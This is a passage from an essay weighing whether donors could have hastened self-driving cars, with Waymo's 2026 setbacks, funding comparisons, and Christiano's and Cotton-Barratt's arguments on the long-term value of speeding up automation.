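Reliability problems are the documented cause of some delays in 2026. In May, Waymo suspended freeway rides throughout the US and paused its service in Atlanta while it updated its software for construction zones and flooded roads (Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026)). It began restoring freeway rides at the end of July. In November, after more trouble with construction zones on Highway 101, California's motor-vehicle department ordered the cars off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). Waymo then pulled them from freeways across the country, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Construction zones could still stop the service after 270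 million miles of driving.

For the years before 2020, the cause has to be inferred, but reliability is again the best explanation. The main alternatives are regulation, public trust and capital.

Regulation does not explain the early delay well. Nevada had expressly permitted the cars by 2014, but twelve years later Waymo's service in Las Vegas covered only 24 square miles and was still not open to everyone. A donor who had paid to get a law like Nevada's passed two years sooner would have gained nothing from it. The law matters more once the cars are ready. California's utilities regulator approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August 2026, and the service there opened to everyone two months later, so its opening date may well have depended on the approval. Lobbying is probably a better use of a donor's money now than it was when Christiano proposed it.

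A lack of willing passengers does not explain much of the delay either. Waymo accepted nearly 150,000 riders from its interest list in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before opening to everyone. Publicity in 2013 would have raised demand for a service that did not yet exist. Trust did matter after crashes, as Cruise found, but a donor could have protected it mainly by making the cars safer or the companies more candid, rather than by advertising.

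Capital has been plentiful in recent years. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024 (Heinzl and Ludlow, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*, 2024) and $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion (Waymo, *Accelerating our global growth*). Its parent company, Alphabet, was expected to supply $13 billion of the $16 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Waymo borrowed another $5 billion in October 2026.

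Philanthropic funding is small by comparison. For 2026, Coefficient Giving allocated $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, a sixteenth of the February round. According to Hong's figures, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $22 million a day. Coefficient Giving's $120 million fund for speeding up innovation would cover less than six days of those losses.

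The field was much smaller in 2013, but getting from a faultless demonstration to a dependable service took years of driving and more money than anyone but a very rich backer could provide. Even billions were not enough for Cruise. A donor funding a company would also have had to choose the right one, though money given to a firm that later closed would not have been a complete loss, since its engineers took their knowledge elsewhere.

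The best opportunity for a donor may have been to fund an agreed method of proving safety, which the field lacked in 2014. Twelve years later, the most prominent comparison with human drivers is the largest robotaxi company's study of its own cars. An independent body that collected crash and mileage data from every company, and published the results using the same measures for each, might have given regulators grounds to approve safe cars sooner and to stop unsafe ones before they hurt someone. How much time this would have saved is unknown, because it could not have made the cars better at driving through roadworks.

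## Does an earlier arrival do good in the long run?

Some effective altruists care about people who will live centuries from now nearly as much as about people alive today. There may be vastly more people in the future, so these donors judge a cause mainly by its long-term effects. If self-driving cars spread a year sooner, thousands of people who would have died on the road that year will live. But that gain is temporary, and the world may look much the same by 2200 either way.

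The Effective Altruism Forum entry *speeding up development* describes a distinction that the philosopher Nick Beckstead drew in 2013. A "proximate benefit", such as saving a life, is fairly short-run and predictable. Speeding up development brings forward advances that would have happened anyway. A "trajectory change", such as a lower risk of human extinction, alters where the world ends up. Christiano's case for self-driving cars rests on proximate benefits, so a donor focused on the far future needs some reason to think that an earlier arrival would also change the world's trajectory.

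### Christiano's doubts about progress

Getting self-driving cars earlier might do good in the long run because the benefits of good deeds compound. A driver who survives, for example, goes on to work, raise children and help other people. Christiano told Stafforini that the benefits of most good deeds soon compound only at about the world's growth rate. A cash gift to a poor family earns a very high return at first, but the return falls as the benefits spread to more people. He suggested thinking of a good deed as multiplying the donor's money once, after which the benefit grows at the same pace as everything else.

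Suppose a $1,000 gift quickly does $3,000 worth of good, which then grows by 3% a year and reaches $3,090 after one year. A donor who instead invests the $1,000 at 5% for that year can then give $1,050 and do $3,150 worth of good. The high initial return is therefore not a reason to give sooner. The lasting effects of a life or an hour saved by a self-driving car probably grow no faster than those of other good deeds.

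In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) considered the broader argument that contributing to progress must be very valuable because progress has made life much better. He accepted this for people living in the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, and thought that society underestimates how much they gain. But he rejected it for the very long run, because growth has to stop eventually. Even at 1% a year, an economy would become more than 10^43 times larger in 10,000 years. He expected our distant descendants to live in a "saturated" world where further progress makes little difference, so it would hardly matter to them whether their ancestors got there a year earlier.

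Christiano gave the example of replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living through the nineteenth century would have had much better lives, but afterwards the same things would have happened, only 100 years sooner.

A more advanced society may cope better with a disaster, but Christiano thought that humans create nearly all the problems that could permanently change human affairs. Faster progress therefore brings those problems forward at almost the same rate as the means of solving them. It does help against natural threats, such as asteroids, whose timing does not depend on progress. In the comments, he put the yearly risk from these and from hostile aliens at under 0.01%. Bringing all progress forward by a year would spare humanity one year of that risk, so it would raise the chance of survival by less than one in 10,000, and self-driving cars are only a small part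 of all progress. He found the idea that fast progress makes society work better interesting but speculative.

Christiano thought it about ten times more important to change which kinds of progress come first, so that people learn to solve problems before they learn to create them. He ranked better collective decision-making above the productivity benefits of automation. That makes self-driving cars a weak choice for improving the far future unless they do something besides saving lives and time.

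Christiano already held this view before the proposal about self-driving cars. In *How useful is “Progress”?*, on the same blog, Christiano (2013) had argued that faster progress changes how soon the world reaches its destination, but not what that destination is. In comments under his *link blog on effective altruism*, he explained the idea by splitting an action's effects into a part parallel to progress and a part at right angles to it. For someone who values all generations equally, the second part will usually matter much more.

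The philosopher Toby Ord later showed that hastening progress might do harm. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), he imagines moving all of civilisation forward by a year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, it skips a year at today's quality of life and gets an extra year at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. If progress causes the end, for example through a lethal invention, the end comes a year sooner and humanity loses a year. If a year is worth 1 now and 10 at the end, humanity gains 9 in the first case and loses 1 in the second. Ord does not say which is more likely. Self-driving cars are unlikely to end humanity, but it is harder to say that of every technology the same research might hasten.

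### A rehearsal for later automation

In February 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Farquhar proposed a way the cars might change the trajectory. They worked at the Global Priorities Project, based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and wrote their article as a companion to Christiano's case, covering the long term. Britain's transport department had just said that self-driving cars could be tested on any road in the country, as long as a human driver was ready to take over.

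Cotton-Barratt and Farquhar expected much more automation within their readers' lifetimes, for example in medical diagnosis, and cited an estimate that about half of jobs in developed economies might be automated in the coming decades. Self-driving cars would make society face some of the same problems early. Engineers would have to build systems that withstand sabotage and unknown errors in their code. Lawmakers would have to decide who is liable when a system fails, and give everyone involved a reason to prevent failures. People who lost their jobs would need new kinds of work.

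Society will probably get some of this wrong at first, and mistakes do less harm while the stakes are moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Farquhar thought it might make sense to introduce self-driving cars slowly if they were the last big step in automation. Because larger steps are coming, they put a high value on what society learns from self-driving cars.

The earlier arrival of self-driving cars helps society prepare for other automated systems only to the extent that the lessons carry over. Rules on who pays after a crash may help settle who pays when an automated system misdiagnoses a patient, since both cases involve a maker, an owner and an injured person. The Cruise accident in 2023 showed regulators that they need a full and honest account of what went wrong, a lesson that applies to almost any automated system. But a car crash is visible and happens in one place, whereas a diagnostic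 system could make the same subtle mistake in thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Experience with cars may also teach little about how to handle systems that can do most kinds of office work.

An earlier arrival could also do lasting harm. One reader of the article pointed out that self-driving cars would in many ways be cheaper to own, so people would buy more of them. The reader cited *The Conundrum*, in which David Owen blames the car for sprawl across North America. A city that spreads out because commuting has become easy will stay spread out for a long time.

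### Would society have longer to prepare?

Another reader asked why delaying self-driving cars would make later changes more sudden. A delay might instead push back every later technology by the same amount, leaving society just as much time to prepare for each one.

Cotton-Barratt replied that his argument did not mainly depend on later change being faster. He thought society would learn more about automation from self-driving cars than from most other advances, because the cars are highly visible, affect the whole economy and need new rules. It would learn almost nothing from better AI in computer games, though that could still contribute to automation in the long run. He also thought that adopting the cars earlier at a given level of technology would give society longer to deal with the issues before the technology improved further.

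The reader was not convinced, so Cotton-Barratt offered a toy model. In it, the date when people adopt some later automation technology, X, depends mainly on when X is good enough and little on when they adopt self-driving cars. Adopting the cars early therefore leaves more time before people adopt X.

The reader then applied the same reasoning to Y, an automation technology that people had already adopted. Delaying the cars leaves more time between Y and the cars, so the model could equally be used to argue for delay. The table illustrates the model with invented dates.

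| | Y | Cars | X | Years from Y to cars | Years from cars to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars arrive early | 2000 | 2030 | 2050 | 30 | 20 |
| Cars arrive late, X keeps its date | 2000 | 2040 | 2050 | 40 | 10 |
| Cars arrive late, X slips by two years | 2000 | 2040 | 2052 | 40 | 12 |
| Cars arrive late, X slips by ten years | 2000 | 2040 | 2060 | 40 | 20 |

If X still arrives on the same date, getting self-driving cars ten years earlier gives society ten more years to prepare for X and ten fewer to prepare for the cars. This is a good trade if the ten years gained are more valuable than the ten lost. The reader thought Cotton-Barratt had to show that the gap between the cars and X would be shorter than the gap between Y and the cars. Cotton-Barratt answered that it matters more to get the next steps right than to get self-driving cars or any earlier automation right. The reader replied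 that the two claims are much the same, because if a "step" means a change of a given size, faster change just means that the steps come closer together.

Both sides of the exchange fit into a short formula. Suppose that bringing the cars forward by one year brings X forward by *r* years, and that a year between the cars and X is worth *v* times as much, as preparation, as a year before the cars. Society loses one of the earlier years and gains 1 − *r* of the later ones, so, measured in earlier years,

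net gain = *v*(1 − *r*) − 1.

If X's date doesn't change, *r* is 0 and early cars help whenever *v* is more than 1. If X is delayed by two years when the cars are delayed by ten, *r* is 0.2 and *v* has to be more than 1.25. If everything shifts together, *r* is 1 and early cars make society lose a year of preparation, however important X is.

Cotton-Barratt's claim that later steps matter more is a good reason to expect *v* to be above 1. Christiano's interview supports that claim, since he expected technology to keep creating problems with unprecedented potential to affect the future. But the reader's final point is that people can learn about automation by thinking and writing about it before anyone adopts it. This makes the years before the cars more useful and favours moving all adoption later. How much people learn that way is an empirical question, but liability law, at least, develops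 largely through real cases.

A donor can change these gaps only slightly. In a small field, a $100 million gift might bring self-driving cars forward by 84 days. That would lengthen a 20-year gap by just over 1% if X's date did not change. In a field that spends $10 billion a year, the same gift would lengthen the gap by about a day.

### Hastening the cars or the technology behind them

The argument therefore favours getting people to use self-driving cars sooner, without speeding up the automation technology behind them. Cotton-Barratt admitted that adoption might speed up the technology a little. He was much more sceptical that speeding up automation as a whole would be good, because society would have less time to prepare for what followed.

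Christiano's four levers differ in how much they speed adoption and how much they advance the technology. Legal work mainly affects adoption, since a law that allows finished cars in a state does little to bring X closer. Publicity also mainly affects adoption, although excitement about the cars may attract investment to other kinds of automation. In testing, a trial that proves a car safe helps adoption, while test miles that improve the driving software also advance the technology.

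Research money may bring forward both the cars and X. A cheaper laser scanner mostly helps cars, but better machine vision could help many kinds of robot. If a research grant brings the cars forward by three months and X by two, society gets only one more month between the cars and X, and two fewer months to prepare for X in every other way. By the formula, the grant does good only if a year after the cars arrive is worth more than three years before they do.

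However, reliability was the main obstacle for most of the time since 2013, so legal work and publicity could have done little to speed up the cars' arrival. OpenAI also released ChatGPT, part of the next wave, in 2022, before most Americans could hail a robotaxi, so self-driving cars did little to prepare society for it. They could still help society prepare for later steps.

Christiano made a related argument about AI in 2023. He opposed holding back a method of training AI systems on human feedback, arguing that people would underestimate AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". In a comment, he said it was plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring forward the overall timeline by only half a year. That breaks even if later years are twice as valuable, as the formula gives when *r* is 0.5 and *v* is 2. He thought that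 faster AI progress had probably gone from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

He was replying to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, which argued that there is no clear line between using existing abilities and discovering new ones. Cotton-Barratt's distinction has the same problem, because self-driving cars collect data and earn money as people use them, and their makers can use both to improve the software. The line is clearer for a law or a safety standard than for a company's research budget.

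Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject with Lizka Vaintrob in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They recommended speeding up particular uses of AI that reduce catastrophic risks, partly by removing barriers to their adoption. Even a small speed-up might matter if it made a protective tool arrive before the danger it guards against. But they thought the most obviously profitable uses might be sped up by only weeks or months, because companies are already pursuing them. Self-driving cars are one of these profitable uses, and they are not aimed at a catastrophic risk.

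Even in 2015, Cotton-Barratt did not think the long-run argument justified much effort. When a reader of his article with Farquhar asked how ordinary people could help, he said he knew of no particular opportunities. He guessed that people should take a good opportunity if one came up but not spend much time searching for one.
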